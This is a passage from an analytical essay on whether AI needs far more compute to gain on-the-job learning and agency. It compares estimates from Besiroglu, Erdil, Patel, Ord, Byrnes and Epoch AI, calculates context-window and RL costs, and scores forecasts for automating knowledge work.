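Some of the growth also comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that their length has increased 1.4-fold a year. It also estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. It projects that developers will reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold. Sevilla and Edelman, in *AI in 2040*, expected it to fall further, to between 2.5-fold and threefold, and thought the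 slowdown might already have begun in 2025.

The table shows how slower growth would affect Besiroglu's estimate. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year and that each new ability needs five orders of magnitude more effective compute.

| Yearly growth in training compute | When this might apply | Years per ability, compute only | Years per ability, with algorithms |
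|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | The trend since 2020 continues | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 3.6× | Training runs stop getting longer | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 2.5× | Training grows only as fast as new chip capacity | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| 1.49× | Spending stops growing and only chips improve | 17 | 7.7 |

If algorithms depend on scale, the true figures would lie between the last two columns. Besiroglu is referring to the bottom row when he says that only three or four orders of magnitude are left. Compute would still grow after that, but much more slowly.

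Estimates of the physical limits roughly agree with him. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from August 2024, concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that developers would run short of electricity first and then of chips. As of July 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to train xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. The 2030 run would be about 400 times as large, a difference of 2.6 orders of magnitude. By Besiroglu's count, that is enough for a little less than one new ability by 2030.

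The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But companies are building large sites faster than Epoch AI had expected. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast Hyperion, Meta's very large data centre, for late 2029 or 2030. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's trends page forecasts that the site will have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest data centre known today.

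The leading laboratories can also increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic might grow about fourfold in 2026. If the laboratories' compute kept growing fourfold a year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would rise from a quarter to all of it in about three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply, and they need some of it to serve customers.

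Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says current trends could feasibly last until the end of the decade, though nervous investors, strict regulation or shortages of chips and power could end them sooner. Besiroglu's estimate of how much further compute can grow therefore looks reasonable, but his estimate of how much compute each new ability needs is much less secure.

### How many abilities are there?

Besiroglu's result depends on how he divides up what AI has learned. He counts three abilities gained over nine orders of magnitude of compute, so three missing ones would take nine more. If we count translation, programming, mathematics and each major game separately, we might get nine abilities at one order each. The missing abilities on his list would then take only three or four more orders. But a finer count would probably split the missing abilities too. The answer depends on the ratio of missing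 abilities to those AI already has, and nobody knows how to measure it.

Models can also gain several abilities at once. Language models learned to summarise, translate and write code from the same training. If one training run improved both agency and long coherence, Besiroglu would have counted its compute twice.

Erdil's doubts about the counting point the other way. In a conversation with Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, he said that intelligence seems to contain more separate competences the closer one looks. People notice some of them only after AI has mastered the others. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used to ask what would happen to one object if you moved another one underneath it. Models got better at such questions, but this did not transform the economy, so something else must have been missing. Erdil said that someone in 2010 could equally well have thought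 that only one or two problems remained.

Learning on the job may be one of the abilities that people noticed late. Neither Besiroglu nor Erdil named it in April 2025, and Patel published his essay about it in June. Barnett came close when he told Erdil that models lose track of a conversation after a few hours, while most jobs depend on a long history and a period of onboarding. If learning on the job is part of long coherence, it needs no extra compute in Besiroglu's scheme, but counting it as a fourth ability would raise the total from nine orders of magnitude to twelve.

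It isn't clear that greater scale improves learning at all. Larger models gained more from self-distillation, but in Continual Learning Bench they didn't always gain more from experience. Scores on tests of learning improved during 2026, but this may be due as much to training models to keep notes as to making them larger.

Situational awareness at work is closer to what Erdil calls common sense, which he distinguishes from coherence over long tasks. He describes a test in which one of ten files contains a password worth three dollars, and opening each file costs a dollar. Finding the password takes five or six files on average, so a model should open none of them. The models opened them anyway and lost money. A longer memory would not have helped, because the whole problem fits in a paragraph.

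### Did compute bring the abilities?

Compute and AI abilities have grown together, but that alone does not prove that more compute produced the new abilities. Besiroglu has to show that it did before using past progress to estimate how much compute further abilities will need.

As evidence, Erdil says that better algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and that several important ones were ways of using chips well. The Transformer, for instance, let chips do more of the work in parallel. Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. He also cited an informal survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers thought they would still make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of the compute. Erdil replied that a researcher with few chips still benefits from discoveries made by people with many, so the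 survey can't show what would happen if the whole field had a thirtieth of the compute, which no one has tried.

Some past progress also required new methods, which more compute alone would not have produced. Erdil points out that the game-playing systems of the 2010s looked like the start of something general, but didn't work well when applied to mathematics. With a thousand times more compute, AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing itself, would have been better at board games but still unable to write a letter.

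Besiroglu puts the training compute of a human brain at around 10²⁴ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. The brain figure is very rough, but the comparison suggests that current models lack a good enough method rather than enough compute. Erdil accepts this. He told Barnett that he expects researchers to solve agency by finding something new and then scaling it up, as they did with reasoning, and that he doesn't expect the next few GPT models to gain it just by being larger. Compute still matters in this account, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to new methods. But if that is its role, there is no reason for each discovery to take the same three orders of magnitude more compute.

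### Patel's one per cent

Patel's main reply was that two of the most important advances had needed little extra compute. He said that OpenAI turned a language model into ChatGPT with about 1 per cent more compute, and that reasoning also took only a small fraction of the total. He asked why using a computer, or working towards a goal for a long time, should be different.

Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks simple to develop only to someone who already has a large language model. In 2015 a developer would first have needed tens of thousands of chips and trillions of words of text, and then ways to make the model fast enough to be useful. He thought agency might look just as simple in three or five years, after a lot of work that people would by then take for granted. Patel said the difference was that developers now had the large model to build on. Erdil replied that people could have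 said the same about AlphaZero.

Patel and Besiroglu can both be right about the past, because Patel counts only the compute used in the last step to a new ability, while Besiroglu includes the compute used in all the steps before it. They disagree about whether today's models are capable enough for agency or learning on the job to be one step away. The history of chat and reasoning can't settle this, because it includes only abilities for which the base models turned out to be good enough.

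The last step of training now takes more compute than it used to. Sevilla and Edelman describe Grok 4 as Grok 3 with additional reinforcement learning, and think the added training took less compute than Grok 3, though it could still have taken far more than 1 per cent as much. But even if a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for everything before it, total compute would only double. That is an increase of 0.3 orders of magnitude, a tenth of the increase Besiroglu assumes a new ability needs.

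### What has happened since April 2025?

Patel also showed his guests METR's time horizons, which were then doubling about every seven months. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon in February 2025 would have grown to just under three hours in a year, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In its January 2026 update, METR estimated that horizons had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, though it later found that its method had overstated the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. It measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and says that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

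Erdil had objected that researchers rarely face problems like METR's tasks, which have to be compact and easy to score, such as repairing a model after someone has scrambled part of it. Since most of the tasks involve software, he could also argue that the longer horizons come from programming and reasoning, which he and Besiroglu had already counted. But a model that works correctly for the equivalent of 12 hours must also keep to a plan and recover from mistakes, which is a large part of what they meant by agency and coherence.

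Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if a model could finish an arbitrary new video game that nobody had written about online. GPT-6 Astra has made some progress toward this on ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench, but neither test is as long or as visually demanding as a commercial game.

Progress in using a computer is harder to judge. In 2025, Barnett found that OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, kept repeating the same steps and sometimes couldn't work out how to get to the next page. In 2026, the best agent in the Continual Learning Exam could work through almost half the assignments, though earlier that year another agent had still mishandled the footnotes in Ho's article.

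Developers seem to have achieved these gains with much less than a thousandfold increase in compute. If Grok 4's extra training took less compute than Grok 3, then Grok 3 used more than half of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* guesses that Anthropic used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Claude Mythos 5. That would be at most about five times the compute of the largest models of early 2025, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Compute grew more within Anthropic, but probably by not much more than one order of magnitude. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick as saying that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

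OpenAI also stopped making each GPT generation about a hundred times the size of the last when it released GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-4.5, which relied on a very large initial training run, was widely seen as disappointing. Yet Epoch AI's index of overall capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The new way of training behind reasoning models more than doubled the rate of progress, and there is no sign that training compute grew faster to match.

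By Besiroglu's estimate, an increase in compute of 0.7 orders of magnitude should have produced about a quarter of one new ability. Models have probably gained more than that in agency and coherence, though nobody has a scale for measuring a quarter of an ability. The compute figures for the newest models are also guesses. If OpenAI had used 10²⁸ FLOP to train GPT-6 Astra, twenty times the compute used for Grok 4, extra compute would be a much more plausible explanation for Astra's results.

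## What would on-the-job learning and constant observation cost in compute?

Past progress is a poor guide to how much compute on-the-job learning would need, so this section estimates the cost from three ways a model might learn: keeping a record of its work in the context window, training its weights on that record, or practising the job through reinforcement learning (RL). The estimates assume a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice, and rents for three dollars an hour. Both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the costs of these methods differ by factors of thousands.

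### How many tokens are there in a year of work?

Epoch AI assumes that an agent watching a screen takes two images a second and uses 250 tokens for each. At 500 tokens a second, a context window of 1 million tokens fills up in about half an hour. A window of 10 million tokens fills up in about six hours, and one of 10 billion in about eight months.

The eight-month figure is for an agent that records day and night. Recording an employee who sits at a screen for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would generate 3.6 billion tokens a year, so 10 billion tokens would last almost three years.

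Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000. It rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year. That record would be enough for an AI to notice that a finance director had dropped off an email thread, but an AI doing the work of a video editor or designer would need images as well.

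A year of screen recording therefore takes about a hundred times as many tokens as a year of text. Many of those tokens are redundant, because an office screen often barely changes for minutes at a time. If the agent took one image every ten seconds, it would need 180 million tokens a year instead of 3.6 billion. It might miss a message that appeared briefly, but it would still see most of what a colleague at the next desk would.

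### What does it cost to keep everything in the window?

To read a new token, a Transformer runs it through its weights and compares it with everything already in the window. The comparison, called attention, takes more work as the window fills up. Reading n tokens takes roughly this much arithmetic:

FLOP = 2Nn + 2Ldn²

N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, L is its number of layers, and d is their width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). Doubling the length of the text doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

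The numbers that a Transformer stores for each token take up memory as well. In a common design, the storage in bytes is:

bytes = 2Lhkbn

Each layer stores h groups of k numbers used to find the token's information and another h groups of k numbers that hold the information itself, which is why the formula starts with a 2. Each number takes up b bytes.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an open model whose figures can be put into these formulas. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It has 61 layers with a width of 7,168. With ordinary attention, each new token would take as much arithmetic for attention as for the weights when the window held about 56,000 tokens, and 18 times as much at a million tokens. With eight groups of 128 numbers at two bytes each, the model would store 250 kilobytes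 per token, or 250 gigabytes for a million tokens.

DeepSeek avoids most of this. In one kind of layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro merges the stored numbers for every four tokens into one entry, and for each new token it reads only the 1,024 entries that look most relevant, out of 250,000 when the window holds a million tokens. Another kind of layer merges many more tokens into each entry and reads them all. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts the storage at about 2 per cent of what the common design needs, which would be about five gigabytes for a million tokens.

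A smaller model from September 2026 stores even less in the chips' fast memory: 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as DeepSeek's first model, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its layers share stored entries, and it uses only half as many weights for reading as for writing. Writing each token takes only a quarter more arithmetic when the context window grows from about 4,000 tokens to a million.

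The table compares this newer design with ordinary attention in a model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's size. Times are the total chip time needed to read everything once.

| What the model reads | Ordinary attention: storage | Ordinary attention: chip time | V4.1-Flash: storage | V4.1-Flash: chip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of screen (1 million tokens) | 250 GB | 40 minutes | 0.9 GB | 45 seconds |
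| A year of text and thought (35 million) | 8.7 TB | 31 days | 31 GB | 2 hours |
| Eight months of screen, day and night (10 billion) | 2,500 TB | 6,900 years | 8.9 TB | 16 years |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts at most a million tokens, so its figures in the last two rows are extrapolations. They assume that the extra work per token keeps growing in proportion to the length of the context window, and that reading gets slower at the same rate as writing.

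On these assumptions, reading a year of text would cost about six dollars, and reading the eight-month recording would cost over 400,000 dollars. But reading a full working year with one image every ten seconds would take about two days of chip time, or 140 dollars. The cost of constant observation depends heavily on how often the agent takes an image, because the compute for attention grows with the square of the input length. Taking a twentieth as many images cuts the cost by a factor of almost 400.

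Storage would also be a problem for the full recording. A reader commenting on *How well does RL scale?*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the fast memory of a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips at 14 to 20 terabytes. The stored numbers for one worker's eight months would fill about half of that. The company would also have to pay to have the recording read again whenever it changed models, because those numbers are useful only to the model that produced them.

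Epoch AI reported that context windows had been growing 30-fold a year. At that rate, they would go from one million to 10 billion tokens in less than three years. But DeepSeek's 2026 models have the same one-million-token limit that Gemini 2.5 Pro had in 2025, though DeepSeek has made a window of that size cheaper to use. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive.

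### What does it cost to train on a year of work?

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how the weights should change. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, a year of text takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × (3.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is about 15 hours on one chip, or $45. A model this large wouldn't fit on one chip, but a group of chips could do the same work in less time. Grok 4's training took about 24 million times as much compute. Training on a full working year of screen recording at two images a second would take about two months on one chip, because the model can train on short stretches of the recording without comparing all of it at once.

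A single pass is therefore cheap, but one pass may not be enough to learn the job, and the developer may need to mix in old material to prevent forgetting. If the model goes through the year's text ten times, with nine old tokens for every new one, the cost rises a hundredfold to about 4,400 dollars. Self-distillation, which took two and a half times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, would bring it to about 11,000. That is still far below most office salaries, though doing the 4,400-dollar version for a million workers would take about four times Grok 4's training compute.

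Giving each user a separate set of weights may cost more than the training. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the weights from its memory. Suppose each of the 100 billion weights takes up one byte and the chip can fetch four trillion bytes a second. Fetching them all takes 25 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes half a millisecond. Developers normally spread the fetching time across dozens of users by writing a token for each of them every time the chip fetches the weights. If every user had different weights, the chip would spend 98 per cent of its time waiting for weights to arrive, and each token could cost up to 50 times as much.

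Adapters avoid most of this cost because all users share the frozen weights. A company could also train one set of weights for a thousand employees, but then the model would not learn what a particular manager wants unless it kept notes.

### Why is practice so expensive?

All of this assumes that the record contains what the model should learn. In RL, the model has to learn by trial and error, and on a long job it has to generate a lot of text before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded.

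Ord compares the amounts of information involved in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that during most of pre-training, a model can learn about three bits from each token, since it sees what the next token really was. With a pass-or-fail score, it can learn at most one bit from an entire attempt. If the chance of success is p, the most it can learn is:

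H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives the model an average of one bit of information when it succeeds half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, because failure is then the expected result. Ord estimates that the reasoning for a hard mathematics problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, and guesses that one of METR's longer software tasks takes about a million. For the software task, the model gets less than one bit from a million tokens, compared with about three million bits from the same amount of pre-training text.

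Ord points out that these figures are upper limits, and that some bits of information can be worth more than others. Knowing whether a task succeeded is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on the internet. Partial credit also helps, so an account manager's agent could get some for finding out why a client was unhappy, even if the client left.

Suppose a simulated contract renewal takes a million tokens and the agent succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A model with 100 billion weights would then use 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to generate enough attempts for one success, as much as training once on a full year of text. If it needs a thousand successes to learn the skill, generating the attempts costs about $40,000. That is worth spending on a skill that many employers would pay for, but not on learning one client's habits.

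More computing power also can't speed up real feedback, such as finding out after a month whether a client has renewed. Epoch AI quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who considers this perhaps the best argument for long timelines. Researchers can run several weeks-long experiments at once, but they often need the results of one before they can design the next.

### Would the next big gain need a million times more RL?

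In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel supported his doubts about RL with Ord's claim that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to improve models as much as one new GPT generation did.

The number comes from Ord's October 2025 post *How Well Does RL Scale?*, which starts with two charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. They show how o1's score on a mathematics exam rose with compute. The score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent with 100 times more inference compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent with 100 times more RL compute. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more RL compute, the square of the increase in inference compute. A later chart for OpenAI's o3 shows a roughly similar trend, with a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

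Ord then compares inference with pre-training. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that it takes about 1,000 times more inference compute to get the same gain. This leads to:

100× pre-training ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000² = 1,000,000× RL

According to Ord, developers had already increased the compute used for RL about a millionfold, but they started from so little that this no more than doubled the total compute used for training. He thinks a chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pre-training, though Sevilla and Edelman think it used less. Once the two are equal, using ten times as much compute for RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times larger. For another millionfold increase, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five new data centres and use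 five years of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that inference often gives a better return than RL, but advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis and Ord was estimating slopes from a few points. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was such a small part of total compute.

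Better methods could make a large difference to the compute required. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how RL improves with compute. Epoch AI says the newer RL recipe in this kind of study improved with compute at more than twice the slope of an older method, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

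In the discussion of *How well does RL scale?*, a reader named Jacob disputed Ord's explanation. He argued that if the only difference were that RL extracted 10,000 times less information from each operation, the curve would start later but rise just as steeply. Something has to get worse during training for the slope to be lower. Jacob suggested that longer attempts are one cause. Ord agreed that this could be part of the answer, noting that the attempts of DeepSeek's R1 model grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens during its training. If attempts lengthen steadily, 100 times more compute allows only ten times more training steps.

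Jacob guessed that to match a given factor of increase in pre-training compute, RL compute would have to grow by that factor raised to a power of 1.5 to 2. Ord's figures imply a power of 3. The table shows how much the choice of power matters if RL used half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Assumption | RL increase for one GPT-sized gain | RL compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate (power of 3) | 1,000,000× | 2.5 × 10³² |
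| Jacob's less hopeful guess (power of 2) | 10,000× | 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| Jacob's more hopeful guess (1.5), or twice Ord's slope | 1,000× | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |

Epoch AI estimated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030. The last row is therefore close to what developers might manage, while Ord's estimate is over a thousand times beyond that. Both figures extend a straight line far beyond the data, so neither is a reliable forecast. Ord thinks the line is probably the middle of an S-curve, and Khatri and colleagues fit S-curves to their results.

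Another reader thought Ord was overlooking the main reason for RL, that it raises the level a model can reach however long it thinks. With a lot of inference compute, GPT-5 does much better than GPT-4 does. Ord replied that most of this benefit still comes through longer reasoning, so developers have to pay for it every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI is more optimistic because the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly, as *The Price of Progress* also found. On one mathematics benchmark, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed five million in December, at about a third of the cost.

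Models have kept improving since Ord's post, but this doesn't settle the dispute because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for RL. DeepSeek says it improved V4.1-Flash in later training mainly with more and better practice tasks, and used no new algorithm. This supports Epoch AI's point that better tasks can improve the return on RL, though DeepSeek also increased the number of attempts.

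Ord's estimate is for a general gain as large as GPT-4's over GPT-3, so even if it is exactly right, we can't infer from it how much compute a model would need to learn from one manager's correction. The abstract of *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord's academic version of the post, includes only the 10,000-fold comparison with inference, which is the better-supported part of his argument.

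### What a human lifetime costs

In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, somewhat less than Besiroglu's estimate. He expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP soon. One such run would use as much compute as more than 3,000 lifetimes.

Greenblatt argues that if developers had an algorithm that learned as much from each experience as the best people do, with no more compute than a brain uses, they could build a vastly superhuman AI almost immediately on their existing chips. No one has done this, so either nobody knows such an algorithm, or learning that well takes much more compute per example than a brain uses.

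The comparison can't show which of these is true, and it assumes that developers could find thousands of lifetimes' worth of useful experience and combine it in one system. But it does rule out the idea that human-like learning is well understood and also takes little compute.

It also gives a rough price for a year of learning. If a lifetime means 30 years, one year takes 10²² FLOP, about 500 times as much as a single pass over a year of text. One chip would need 290 days to do this, at a cost of around $21,000. Many employers would pay that for a fully trained colleague. If an AI needed a thousand times more compute than a brain to learn the same things, the price would be $21 million, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

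### Could the right algorithm need very little compute?

Steven Byrnes, the AI researcher whose comparison with immigrants Patel borrowed, expects the compute requirement to be low once someone finds the right method. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimates that signals cross the brain's synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times a second. He counts one operation per signal and concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP a second should be more than enough to match a brain. That is a quarter of the speed assumed here for a single chip.

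He thinks the true requirement is probably lower, because a computer could use the brain's algorithm without simulating its neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it could simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same sum. His other example is a programmer who needed a computer a thousand times faster than a 1990 games console to reproduce the console exactly. Less exact versions had run well on ordinary computers in the 1990s.

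Byrnes estimates a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have spent a few years making it efficient.

He also thinks training it would take little compute. Raising a person to age 20 takes only about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of work. For AI systems like today's, he cites an estimate that training takes several hundred million times as much compute as running the trained model for a comparable period. A brain also learns while it works, so in a system like that, learning on the job might add little to the compute needed to do the job.

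In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes uses a higher figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 30 years, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP in total. He thinks such training could plausibly cost less than $10 million. This estimate depends on four assumptions that he says he doesn't fully believe: human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm, the algorithm is very different from deep learning, people can understand it, and they will eventually find it.

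Byrnes was responding to Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast of AI progress gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5 per cent. She allowed for computers needing about a thousand times more compute than a brain. She pointed out that several companies could already have afforded such a training run, yet none had produced an AI that transformed the world. Byrnes replied that they couldn't have run an algorithm nobody had discovered. This is a fair reply, but it means no failed training run so far can count against his view.

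He lists several ways he might be wrong, and he thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with far more computing power. That would fit the history of language models quite well, and it is also one of Greenblatt's two possibilities.

### How strong is the evidence for "much more compute"?

The evidence is strongest for the costs that engineers have already learned to reduce, and weakest for the claim that matters most to employers.

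| Claim | Kind of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Long context windows are expensive with ordinary attention | Measured | DeepSeek's 2026 models avoid most of the cost |
| Watching a screen for months takes many years of chip time | Extrapolated | Nobody has used such a long window, and fewer images would cost far less |
| RL must grow 10,000-fold to match 100 times more inference | Extrapolated | It comes from a few charts without numbers on the compute axis |
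| A GPT-sized gain needs a millionfold increase in RL | Extrapolated | It adds another uncertain conversion, and better methods could cut it to a thousandfold |
| Learning from one correction, as people do, needs far more compute than today's training | Conjectural | Nobody knows how to do it |
| Understanding a workplace needs far more compute | Conjectural | Nobody has measured how it changes with compute while holding information and training fixed |

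Developers could replace some of the conjecture with measurements by training models of several sizes on the same data, giving each model months of the same office work, and counting how many corrections it needs before it stops repeating a mistake. If the number fell steadily as the models got larger, developers could work out how much compute would bring it down to one. If it stayed the same, more compute alone would probably not reduce it.

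## How do the two gaps change forecasts for automating knowledge work?

Without such measurements, forecasters have to guess when AI will learn on the job. Their guesses range from 2026 to the 2040s, and several forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

Patel's forecasts have changed the most. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing receipts and emailing people for missing invoices. He also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected the AI laboratories to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning would take another five to ten years. In November 2026, he wrote in *The avalanche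 that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or even by 2027.

Two weeks later, Patel published a conversation between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Patel (2026) summarises their latest views in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In April 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had told Patel that they expected full automation of remote work to take much longer than most people in the industry thought. The table compares these forecasts with those of Ryan Greenblatt and of Sholto Douglas and Dario Amodei, who are both at Anthropic.

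| Who | When | Event | Expected date | Role of learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small business's taxes from start to finish | 2028 | Small |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 2032 | It is the event |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Early to mid-2030s | It is the event |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Automated AI research gets round the gap |
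| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | AI learns flexibly on the job | Even odds by the end of 2028 | It is the event |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI surpasses every human expert | 2027; over 50% before 2029 | Automated AI research supplies it |
| Greenblatt | June 2025 | "Things going crazy" | About 2032 | Useful, but AI research comes first |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI does literally all remote work | About 2045 | Not named separately |
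| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Not stated |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | AI does literally all remote work | About 2040 | Not named separately |
| Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | 2026 | It is the event |
| Amodei | August 2025 | Continual learning | No date | Easier than it seems |

Erdil also gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Patel reports that he and Kokotajlo agreed the difference isn't huge, since either number would justify a serious plan. None of them gives a date for when AI will have situational awareness at work.

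### Which forecasts can already be scored?

Douglas's forecast is almost due, and by an employer's standard it looks wrong. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion piece from October 2026, still describes models whose weights stay fixed after release. Douglas could reply that notes count as learning and that "satisfying" is open to interpretation. But the best system on Continual Learning Bench had captured only a quarter of the available improvement, and in late November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 still couldn't be his video editor.

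Patel's forecast for 2026 doesn't look much better. He expected the laboratories to release a real advance that they themselves called continual learning. Mint treats such a release as still to come, and guesses that only safety worries are holding the laboratories back.

Patel seems to have been right about computer use, however. In 2025 Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken expected reliable agents by the end of 2026. A user would say "go do my taxes", and the agent would search emails and shopping orders, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Patel bet against this, partly because there was no large stock of recorded computer use to train on. He also noted that OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to its first reasoning model, even though the idea behind it looks simple in retrospect. In the Continual Learning Exam, the best agent of 2026 completed all five assignments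 in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Those tasks aren't tax returns, but few people would let an agent with that record file their taxes unsupervised.

Erdil's April 2025 prediction about booking flights is hard to score because he gave no success rate. His remarks about video games in the same interview are more revealing. He said AI seemed very far from playing an ordinary new game from Steam, an online shop. He now expects AI that can beat any game on Steam in 2027, along with robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Yet his date for full automation has moved by only five years, so he evidently still thinks jobs require much more than games do.

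Amodei gave no date, so nobody can score his forecast. His newest essay is about pacing AI development, and thezvi's summary of it in *AI #197* describes proposals for legislation but no forecast about continual learning.

### Could automated AI research find the missing method?

Kokotajlo expects AI to learn on the job early because he expects it to automate programming first. In June 2025 he predicted that AI would automate programming around the beginning of 2028. It would then speed up the search for better algorithms, and speed it up again once it did all of AI research. A learning method that seems likely to arrive in 2032 would therefore arrive later in 2028. In his reply to the December essay, he suggested that research might become five times faster, so that five to fifteen years of ordinary research might take one to three.

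In the December essay, Patel had compared the idea to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume, since every copy of the automated researcher would lack a child's ability to learn. He also took the laboratories' spending as a sign that they did not expect to automate their best researchers soon, because a company about to do so would have no need to teach models to make a consultant's slides. This second argument is weak because a company might want revenue from consultants in the meantime.

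By November 2026 he had come to agree with most of Kokotajlo's view, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. AI had gone from failing at school competitions to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He also cites METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer, though this doesn't measure what they achieved.

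The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI proves theorems but shows very little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred proofs, while an AI laboratory wants a recipe that trains better models, even if no one understands why it works. Patel says Douglas believes researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because they already knew about attention. A system that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner.

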